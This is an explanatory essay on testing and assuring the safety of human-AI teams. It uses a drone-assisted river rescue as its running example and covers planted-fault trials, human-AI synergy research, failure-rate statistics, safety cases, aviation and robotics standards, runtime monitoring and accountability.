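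A better machine can make the team worse, as happened with the update to Marvin, the AI in the sorting game. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A test of the two AIs alone would have ranked the high-quality one higher.

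Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that standalone tests and team tests measure different things, and they would keep both, in three tiers. Developers would first screen a system alone, because that is fast and cheap, then try it with simulated partners while the design is still changing, and finally test it with real people before deployment.

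### Who takes part and what to compare

The participants should be people who will do the job, with the same training they will have when they do it. For the river team, that means rescue volunteers, including the least experienced person on the duty roster and someone at the end of a long shift. The drones' engineers shouldn't act as operators because they already know where the software fails.

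The trial then needs to test the person alone, the machine alone and the team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two results that people often confuse. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, and synergy means that it does better than either the person or the machine alone. A trial can't show synergy without testing the machine alone.

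In the river search, "alone" needs a definition. The operator alone could fly the drones by remote control, without their planning and image software. On a calm stretch of water, the drones alone could plan their search and send the boat crew to every detection without the operator's review. If one side can't do any version of the job, the fairest comparison is with the best other arrangement the rescue service could choose.

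The same operator can work under several conditions if the evaluators move the dummies each time and vary the order. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant identified targets under four arrangements, ranging from no help to a machine that acted unless the person vetoed it, and the researchers rotated the order so that practice would not favour any one arrangement. *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* included a condition with a flawless agent in its missile-defence game. The river team could copy this by giving the operator the dummies' true positions. If she still sent the crew to the wrong places, better image software would not solve the problem.

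These invented results come from 40 dummies under each condition:

| | Operator alone | Drones alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummies found, of 40 | 22 | 34 | 32 |
| Average time to find one | 31 minutes | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Boat crew sent to an empty place | 2 times | 11 times | 3 times |

The team finds far more dummies than the operator alone, in half the time, so the drones augment her. It finds two fewer than the drones alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and takes three minutes longer. The operator also prevents eight needless trips into moving water. If the rescue service compared only speed and finds, it would miss this benefit and might remove her.

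Vaccaro's group suggests combining such results by weighting each kind of error by its expected harm, since a rare mistake may matter more than average accuracy. If a missed person counts as 10 and a needless trip as 3, the team does slightly better, with a total of 89 against the drones' 93. If a needless trip counts as 2, the drones do better, with 82 against the team's 86. The rescue service should therefore set the weights before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose weights that favour the system it has already bought.

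### Four planted faults

Ordinary sessions rarely contain the failures that matter most, so evaluators have to create them. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* did this with 113 teams of three, which each carried out two simulated rescues in the game Minecraft. New rubble blocked parts of the search area in the first mission, and the shared map went dark in the second. Most teams had one of six AI advisers, some had a human adviser, and 15 had none.

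Every team met the rubble first and the blackout second, so a comparison of the two missions would mix the effect of the fault with the effect of practice. The river team should vary the order. It could use one fault aimed at each requirement:

| Planted fault | What the evaluators record | What counts as recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Stale map (joint knowledge).** The operator's map stops updating for six minutes but otherwise looks normal. | Who notices, how soon, and which decisions the operator makes from the old map | The operator and drones hold the same map again, and she rechecks those decisions before the boat crew acts on them. |
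| **Unannounced change of plan (prediction).** Drone A skips a bend and turns back early without a message. | Where the operator expects drone A to be, and how long she takes to notice that it isn't there | She learns where it is going, and the team reassigns the skipped stretch before anyone counts it as searched. |
| **Conflicting orders (negotiation).** A trainer playing the police commander sends drone B to the mill pond just after the operator sends it to the island. | Who raises the conflict, what drone B does meanwhile, and the time to a single plan | The person with the final say settles it before drone B commits to either place, and everyone affected holds the new plan. |
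| **Confident wrong detection (trust).** Drone A reports a person with 97 percent confidence, but its camera has found a warm rock. A dummy is drifting elsewhere. | Whether the operator opens the image before sending the crew, and how she treats the next correct report | She stops or redirects the crew in time to reach the dummy, and acts on the next correct report as promptly as before. |

The last fault may be the hardest to recover from. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, so experienced operators should be tested too.

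After a drone falsely reports finding a person, the operator needs to reject that report and still rely on the drone when it is right. If she stopped believing it altogether, she would catch its next false report but miss the next real person it found. Evaluators should therefore measure her reliance on the drone both during the fault and after it.

They also need to distinguish recovery from luck. A crew working from a stale map may happen to go to the right place. The search then ends well even though the team has not recovered, and its score for finding dummies would not show this.

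Some sessions should contain no fault, so that evaluators can count false alarms. A few should contain two faults at once. If drone A wrongly reports a person in a stretch that the stale map shows as unsearched, each mistake supports the other, and the operator may see no reason to doubt either. A trainer must be able to stop any session, and should have a separate view of where the drones and the crew really are.

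### More than one session

In a first session, the operator and the drones have not worked together before. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in an AI teammate tended to fall over time because they had overestimated the teammate at the start. A one-afternoon trial would miss this decline. Longer trials are possible. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 military cadets worked with a human or robot assistant for three months as part of a course.

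The river team might hold six sessions over two months. After each of the first four, the trainers would show the operators where the dummies had been. Only the last two would count towards the decision to deploy, and the trainers would not reveal the dummies' locations until both were over, because operators in a real search seldom learn whom they missed. The evaluators should still report the early sessions. If the team becomes safe only in the fifth session, a new operator needs four sessions of practice before she takes part in a real search.

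### Do teams beat their members?

Vaccaro's group pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a normal curve, the average combination would beat about 74 percent of people working alone, but only about 41 percent of results from the better member alone.

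The losses fell mainly on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which averaged −0.27. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, averaged +0.19, but there were too few of those results to rule out zero. Which side was stronger mattered more than the type of task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

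Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. In both, the participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and had an AI of the same accuracy. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The numbers fit this. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right for about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. People came close to that limit with the birds, but would have done better on the reviews by accepting every answer the AI gave.

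In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. The analysis therefore mostly concerns advice, and its results don't show that teamwork fails. Most of the combinations are closer to an operator checking the drone's images than to a team in which the drones search, the operator decides and the boat crew goes in. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Those averaged +0.22, but three experiments are too few to establish a gain.

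In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) returned to the question, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than their better member (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

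Teams that divided the work did better on both measures in the new analysis. Paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants, which is another reason to recruit real users. But these associations come from comparing different studies, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody has found.

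In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the first analysis was too pessimistic because the participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

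Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. When it did, teams without feedback scored 0.31 below their better member alone, while teams with feedback scored 0.30 above. That gain is based on 24 comparisons, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies tested the idea directly by giving feedback to some people and not others. I find it plausible, because an explanation can teach people when to distrust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong.

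So nobody should assume that the river team will find more people than the drones' image software would alone. If the software is better than the operator at spotting people, adding her judgement may well lower the number found, unless practice has taught her where the software fails.

### A literature built largely on games

There are fewer experiments on fuller teamwork. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, looked for studies in which the machine had its own role and depended on people to reach a shared goal, and found 76 articles. They considered some findings clear and consistent, but called for research into the mechanisms that link a team's inputs to its outcomes. An evaluator can help by recording who noticed a fault and what they did next, as well as whether the search succeeded.

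The settings limit how far such results apply. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that teams of people and AI had no agreed testbed and that each laboratory had developed its own. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 104 experiments, lists gaming among the larger areas of research, alongside aviation, defence, emergency response and health care. It reports that research has shifted since 2020 towards applied work with higher stakes, but still calls for longer studies in real workplaces.

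Games let researchers repeat a fault exactly and record every move, but they leave out cold hands, bad radio reception and the fear of getting someone killed. Good results in Minecraft or a cooking game justify trying a design in a river exercise, but they shouldn't replace the exercise.

### The US Air Force's planning trial

In September 2025 the US Air Force held DASH 3 in Las Vegas. It was the third in a series of short experiments on human-machine teaming. Six companies and one Air Force team brought software that generates courses of action, or plans for tasks such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part.

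According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's news service, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The account also describes the software as "up to 90% faster", but cutting the time from 19 minutes to one would be a reduction of about 95 percent, so the two figures may come from different measurements.

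The main comparison is between software alone and people alone. Neither DVIDS nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives a figure for plans that people and software made together. One participant said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A test of teamwork would have measured how long people took to finish those plans and how many faults they missed.

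The comparison also favoured the software in several ways. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems involving several services, though most had trained for air operations. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and that people often forgot or misremembered the contents. The developers of the best tool had adjusted its spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. If that preparation took hours, the one-minute figure leaves out most of the work.

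Choosing the best of seven tools also raises the figure. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 85 percent and each produced 30 plans, the best would score about 93 percent on average by chance alone. The organisers could correct for this by choosing the best tool on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

The previous experiment, DASH 2, came closer to testing a team. In its final demonstrations, the U.S. Air Force compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without software. The Air Force's Air University says researchers also collected data on workload and teaming dynamics.

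However, the published speed figures again describe the software. Major General Robert Claude, an Air Force project official, said that it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that he also said not all the software's plans were viable. For example, it might choose a heat-seeking weapon in cloudy weather. DASH 3 didn't fully test whether developers had fixed this, because the simulation couldn't include weather properly and staff introduced weather effects by hand.

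DASH 3 is therefore fairly good evidence that software can draft plans quickly when people prepare its data, but it provides little evidence about teamwork. Drafting is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the planning process, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### How many trials without a failure?

A team that never fails in testing may still fail in use. The calculation behind the 29 faultless test outages gives a general rule. If p is the true failure rate, its 95 percent upper bound is the value at which the chance of n independent trials without a failure falls to 5 percent:

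(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the evaluators can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. To claim that it is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take about 1,000 days at three exercises a day.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that fails once in 300 trials can claim only that its failure rate is below 1.6 percent. It would need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1 percent.

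The trials must also be independent, and trials with the same operator are not. Suppose ten operators each complete 30 trials. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per operator and ρ measures how alike one operator's results are. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to nearly 4. The evaluators can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every result is the same. They should recruit more operators rather than ask the same ten to complete more trials.

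Planting faults can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose records show that the map goes stale in 2 percent of searches, and the team recovers from all 60 stale maps that the evaluators plant. The chance that it fails to recover from a stale map is then below about 5 percent, so it should fail because of one in fewer than 0.1 percent of searches (0.02 × 0.05). Without planted faults, showing the same limit would take about 3,000 searches with no such failure.

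This shortcut covers only stale maps, and it depends on the 2 percent figure, which is an estimate. The planted faults must also be as hard to notice as real ones. The evaluators would have to repeat the exercise for every kind of fault they know about, and they would still have no figure for the kinds they haven't thought of, which can at least turn up by chance in ordinary trials.

### Simulated people

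If 3,000 exercises are too many, a developer may want to simulate the operator as well as the drones. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) simulates five people and five robots in five scenarios, running each scenario 50 times. Across the scenarios, robot reliability ranges from 40 to 90 percent and people's starting trust from 20 to 70. Trying this many combinations with real rescue teams would be impractical.

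The developer chooses how the modelled people behave, so three thousand simulated searches without a failure put an upper bound only on the simulated team's failure rate. If the model leaves out fatigue, the simulated operator will never miss a warning because she is tired, however many times the developer runs the simulation.

The scenario labelled "optimal" differs from the baseline in the robots' reliability and transparency, how often team members communicate and collaborate, and how long they have worked together. A better result in the "optimal" scenario could come from any of these differences.

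Language models can play the human team members instead, so the developer does not have to write rules for their behaviour. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) compares such teams with records of real three-person teams in a Minecraft rescue, and has the simulated members fill in a survey about trust, coordination and communication. Similar survey answers from simulated and real members would be weak evidence for safety, because people's own confidence ratings are a poor indicator of whether they have missed a fault. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably underrepresent the biases, fatigue, emotion and variety of real people, and would use them only for screening and early design.

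Within those limits, a developer could use simulation to run thousands of combinations of faults, timings and lost messages, find the ones that make the planner fail, and include the worst of them in exercises with real operators. She should also write down the simulation's prediction before each exercise. If it predicts that 5 percent of operators will follow a false detection and 40 percent do, she knows not to use it for that fault.

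Real operators can also work with simulated drones. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends this kind of testing to try out interfaces, set limits on what the machine may decide, measure workload, and design how people and machine hand over tasks. As the system matures, the same equipment can train its operators. The river team could use a simulator to test faults that are too dangerous to cause over water, such as a drone losing power above the boat crew.

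## Arguing that the team is safe and keeping the argument true

After the trials, the head of the rescue service must use the test results to decide whether to send the team to a real river. To do that, he or she needs what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to explain what the results are meant to show, how far they show it, and what will happen if something still goes wrong during a search.

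The evidence has to include attempts to prove the argument wrong. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, advises testers to try to make the system misbehave. If they find no negative evidence, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

### A case for the river team

The top claim might read: "In daylight searches of this valley, with the tested software and operators who have finished their practice sessions, the team is acceptably safe for its boat crew, people on the banks and the missing person." The claim includes the missing person because wrongly marking a stretch as clear can cause a death, just as a falling drone can.

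Five claims support it, one for each requirement and one for what happens when a requirement fails. The results are invented and come from the earlier tests.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint knowledge.** The operator and the drones agree on what has been searched and when, and they are right. | Blank-map tests; recovery from all 60 planted stale maps | Some correctly marked stretches were searched too long ago to rely on |
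| **Prediction.** The operator can foresee where a drone will reappear, and the drones keep clear of people. | Tests of place and time; recorded walks along the bank | The recordings include few runners |
| **Negotiation.** Everyone affected acts on one agreed plan. | Agreement within 45 seconds in 34 of 40 negotiations | That is 85 percent, and the requirement was 90; the team also missed 4 of 20 planted conflicts |
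| **Trust.** The operator relies on the drones' reports only where they are reliable. | 59 dummies found in a row on gravel; records of which images she checked | No comparable run under trees |
| **Fallback.** When any of these fails, the team reaches a safe state in time. | Exercises with planted faults | Faults that nobody thought to plant |

The negotiation claim does not meet its threshold, and good results in the other rows can't make up for that. The service could improve the planner and test again, or narrow the top claim to searches in which drones keep to a fixed division of the river.

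The last claim needs a definition of "safe state". A self-driving car can often pull over and stop, but if the river team stops, the canoeist is still in the water. A better fallback has the drones fly home at a preset height, away from the crew. The crew keeps searching by eye and radio, and treats every stretch without a confirmed recent search as unsearched.

### Why the fallback matters

A team that meets each of the four requirements in 95 percent of searches may still fail at least one of them in one search out of five. If the lapses are unrelated, the team meets all four in 81 percent of searches. Otherwise the figure can be anywhere from 80 percent, if no two lapses ever fall in the same search, to 95 percent, if they always coincide.

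To cut that to one search in a hundred just by meeting the requirements more often, the team would have to meet each one in 99.75 percent of searches. People don't read maps or check images that consistently. A fallback that works in 19 lapses out of 20 achieves the same result, since 5 percent of 20 percent is 1 percent.

That sum assumes the fallback works equally well whatever has failed. It may work less well when the lapses always coincide, because the operator then has a wrong map, doesn't know where the drones are going, has no agreed plan and believes a false report. If the fallback depends on her noticing, it might work only half the time. Since 5 percent of searches go wrong in this case, the team would fail in 2.5 percent of all searches. That is a higher failure rate than in the case the sum ranked worst, although the sum ranked this case best.

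The fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the four requirements. A drone that flies home when a timer runs out doesn't need an agreed plan, and a boat crew that turns back at a fixed time doesn't need the map. The evaluators also have to test the fallback directly. By the same reasoning as for the dummies, 59 successful recoveries in a row from one kind of lapse would support a claim that the fallback works at least 95 percent of the time for that kind.

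### Cooperation and collaboration in aviation

The river team has to choose its own thresholds, but regulators have begun to set out what a mixed team must be able to do. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation (Level 2A), the machine helps a person reach their own goal. Designers fix the division of tasks in advance, and the machine reports what it decides or does. In collaboration (Level 2B), the person and the machine share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and they can reassign tasks as they work.

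The river team collaborates because its planner makes counter-proposals and reassigns searches. It could drop to cooperation if each drone searched a fixed half of the river and the operator made every change. Most of EASA's objectives for teaming would then no longer apply, but the operator would have to work out the flying times herself when someone reported a red canoe.

At either level, a task belongs to the person or the machine, never to both at once, but at Nagoya the first officer and the autopilot were both controlling the aircraft's pitch.

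EASA's objectives for collaboration cover joint knowledge and negotiation well. The machine must build a representation of the situation, including the user's state, and revise it when the user asks. It must detect when the user's strategy is worse than another, argue for the better one and handle a refusal. Another objective is for the machine to detect poor decisions made under time pressure, perhaps from stress in the user's voice. The objections to machines judging people apply to this objective.

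Prediction gets less attention. EASA wants the machine to inform the crew before it takes any action that affects the flight, such as lowering the undercarriage. But these objectives include no test of whether the crew can foresee what the machine will do, and they set no numerical thresholds.

The treatment of trust is weaker still. EASA suggests that users who trust the system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with low trust may want more detail to build their trust. A user who trusts the system too much would then get the least help in finding its mistakes. In a more recent paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that operators may trust a system too much or too little. EASA slides (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*) also show the agency moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives.

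These objectives are guidance so far. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). They cover assistance to people and human-AI teaming, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, the comment period had closed, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published its planned second proposal, which would set requirements for particular areas of aviation.

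EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June. It adds reinforcement learning and machines that work with a remote person or with no person at all. The 2024 issue excludes reinforcement learning and any model that keeps learning after approval, so it would not cover a river planner trained by trial and error.

### Robots, the AI Act and York

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, largely avoids the problem of predicting intent. Its 2025 revision absorbed earlier guidance on people and robots that share a workspace. It uses "collaborative" to describe the application, not the robot, because an arm that is safe with a foam pad may be dangerous with a blade.

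One method in the standard makes the robot slow down or stop before a person can reach it. The usual calculation assumes that she walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to react and stop, she covers 0.8 metres in that time. A robot moving at one metre per second covers about another 0.3 metres if it reacts in the first tenth of a second and then brakes evenly. It must begin reacting when she is at least 1.1 metres away, plus allowances for sensor error and the reach of her arms.

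This doesn't require an estimate of where she is going, and it protects her even if nobody listed her goal as a possibility. It works because a stopped robot is usually safe. The standard is little help to a team that must agree on a plan or decide which of the machine's reports to believe.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, and must remain aware of automation bias. These requirements cover part of joint knowledge and one side of trust, but awareness is a modest demand, as the pilots who obeyed the false engine alert showed. The Article doesn't mention under-reliance, and the power to override lets the overseer direct the system but not negotiate with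 it.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) objects that the Act promotes "trustworthy" AI without a systematic account of trust. The Act relies instead on expert guidelines from 2019. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), those guidelines assume that a machine can be an object of trust, which is open to dispute.

Companies had expected many of the high-risk duties to start in August 2026. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March, Finland warned that additions to an amending law could delay its adoption until close to that date. The amending law took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through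 rules such as those EASA has proposed.

The University of York publishes guidance on building safety cases for autonomous systems. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* asks developers to identify how these interactions could cause hazards and what training people need. It singles out the handover of control and the awareness a person needs to take over. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.8 Human/machine interactions* asks developers to identify how interactions could make the system depart from its required behaviour, but its practical guidance is listed as "To be determined."

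| | Joint knowledge | Prediction | Negotiation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, cooperation | Feedback on decisions and actions | Partly, through explanations | Mostly fixed in advance | Mainly as something to build |
| EASA, collaboration | Yes | Partly, through explanations | Yes | Mainly as something to build |
| ISO 10218 | Little | Replaced by a worst-case distance | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person's knowledge of the machine | Partly, through monitoring | Override and stop only | Over-reliance only |
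| York's two entries | Awareness at handover | As a possible source of hazards | No | Only through training |

A developer could comply with any row of this table and still have no evidence that the operator relies on the machine in the right places.

### Can anyone link team safety to requirements?

Some researchers doubt that a safety case for a team can work with present methods. *Beyond Human Error*, a problem statement from CRUSER, a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, finds no method that connects the properties a whole system must always have with software requirements that engineers can verify. It describes this gap as especially serious for human-machine teams.

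In an ordinary system, engineers break a broad requirement into precise ones, test those and use the results to argue that the whole system meets the broad one. Dstl explains that this works less well with AI, because the broad requirement may be vague and influences the details only indirectly. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, adds that coordination between a system and its operator can itself cause failures.

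In the river search, for example, the team should never abandon a stretch that has a person in it. Engineers can turn this rule into requirements for the camera, the map and the messages, but meeting it also depends on the operator opening the right image while the boat crew is calling her, and no specification can guarantee that she will. Even if every part met its requirements, the engineers might have left out a necessary one, as they would have with the age of each search.

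One reply is that some team-level properties don't depend on the operator. Separate software can keep every drone above a minimum height over the boat, whatever the planner proposes or the operator orders. Because this software is small, engineers may be able to prove that it works, as long as the drone has power and an accurate estimate of its position.

For the rest, the engineers can test the top claim as well as its parts, and compare the results of different methods. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, published in 2026, cites work on "corroborative" verification, which combines simulation, experiments with real people and mathematical checks of a model. When the results disagree, at least one of the models is wrong, and the engineers know where to look for the error. They can use the paired loops of Larwood and colleagues to help choose which failures to include in the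 tests.

These replies only partly answer the sceptics, who are right that nobody can prove a mixed team safe the way an engineer can prove a property of a short program. A safety case doesn't have to be a proof, but it should state which claims the engineers have proved, measured or assumed. For example, "the operator will notice" is often an assumption, and the case should clearly identify it as one.

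### Monitoring a search as it happens

Tests before deployment can't cover every search, so the team's software should also check the four requirements while it runs. The limits given here are examples.

| Requirement | What the software watches | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint knowledge | The plan number and map time on the tablet and each drone | They differ for 45 seconds with a working link | The affected stretches go back to "unsearched" |
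| Prediction | Whether each drone reappears when forecast | It is 30 seconds late | The other drone stays out of its airspace, and the operator starts the lost-drone procedure |
| Negotiation | Conflicting orders and unconfirmed plans | No agreement after 45 seconds | The operator's last valid instruction stands |
| Trust | Whether the operator opens images from under trees | She clears a stretch without opening them | The stretch stays uncleared until someone looks |

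The last monitor is the weakest, because someone can open an image without examining it. A monitor must also use different information from the thing it checks, which the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did not. The river team's tablet could, for example, check a drone's reported position against the direction of its radio signal.

Setting a trigger means balancing false alarms against missed failures. Suppose the region around each forecast should contain the walker in 90 percent of walks, and the software counts misses in batches of ten. If it triggers at three misses, it will raise a false alarm in about 7 percent of batches and detect a fall to 50 percent coverage in about 95 percent of them. If it triggers at four, false alarms drop to about 1 percent and detection to about 83 percent. Three is a sensible choice if the drone only has to keep further from people, but the team might prefer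 four if the trigger would send both drones home.

The response can also come in steps. When negotiation fails, the team can go back to a fixed division of the river, which is a move from what EASA calls collaboration to what it calls cooperation. If that fails too, the drones fly home. EASA points out that a person who loses an AI system may not realise everything she has lost with it, so the system should tell her what is gone. If the planner shuts down, for example, she also loses its warnings about battery charge.

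The log should record what each member had at each moment: the plan number, the map, the forecasts, the images opened and the software version. Without these details, investigators would know that the crew went to the wrong island but not which island was on the operator's screen.

Reviewers should examine every search in which a trigger went off, including those that ended well. Suppose the safety case assumes that joint knowledge lapses in 5 percent of searches, but it lapses in nine of the first 60 instead of the expected three. Even if nobody was harmed, the calculation that justified deployment is wrong, and the service should suspend the team or narrow its use until someone has corrected the case.

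### Which changes void which evidence

A safety case applies only to the team and setting it describes. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance is never "once and for all", and Dstl advises retesting after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware. Repeating every test each time would take up most of a small rescue service's time. The service can instead trace each change to the evidence it affects.

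| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that probably survives |
|---|---|---|
| New image software | Detection rates; limits on reliance; the operator's knowledge of where the camera fails | Tests of maps and messages |
| New planning software | Tests of prediction, negotiation and fallback | Detection rates |
| New operator or boat crew | Results that depend on those people, until they have practised and passed the same tests | Tests of the drones alone |
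| New valley or season | Detection rates; recorded walks; figures for lost links | Proofs about the fixed safety limits |

An update needs checking even if it improves the average score, as the update to Marvin showed. When the tested part changes, the count of faultless trials restarts at zero.

The last column is a prediction and can be wrong. For example, new image software might take longer to run and delay messages that no one meant to change. A short exercise with the whole team after each update would help catch such effects. If a supplier can update a language model without notice, the monitor should also check the model's version and treat an unknown version as a reason to fall back.

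### Who answers for the decision

CRUSER warns that military commanders will avoid even capable systems if they remain responsible for behaviour they have no good reason to trust. It calls for clearer lines of responsibility for the machine and the team. According to Dstl, responsibility is also harder to trace when a system causes harm that the person overseeing it didn't intend.

For the river team, the manufacturer should answer for its claims about the drones, and the evaluators for the tests. The head of the rescue service should answer for the decision to deploy, because she chooses the river, the crew and the level of risk. She needs the authority to refuse. Before she signs, an assessor who neither built the system nor wants to sell it should review the case. Her approval should name the software versions, the setting and an expiry date.

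The operator is responsible for following her training, but the others can't pass their share of the responsibility to her. EASA cautions regulators that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether that person's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. If the safety case allows for a trained operator overlooking one stale map in twenty, the head of the service accepted those misses when she signed it.
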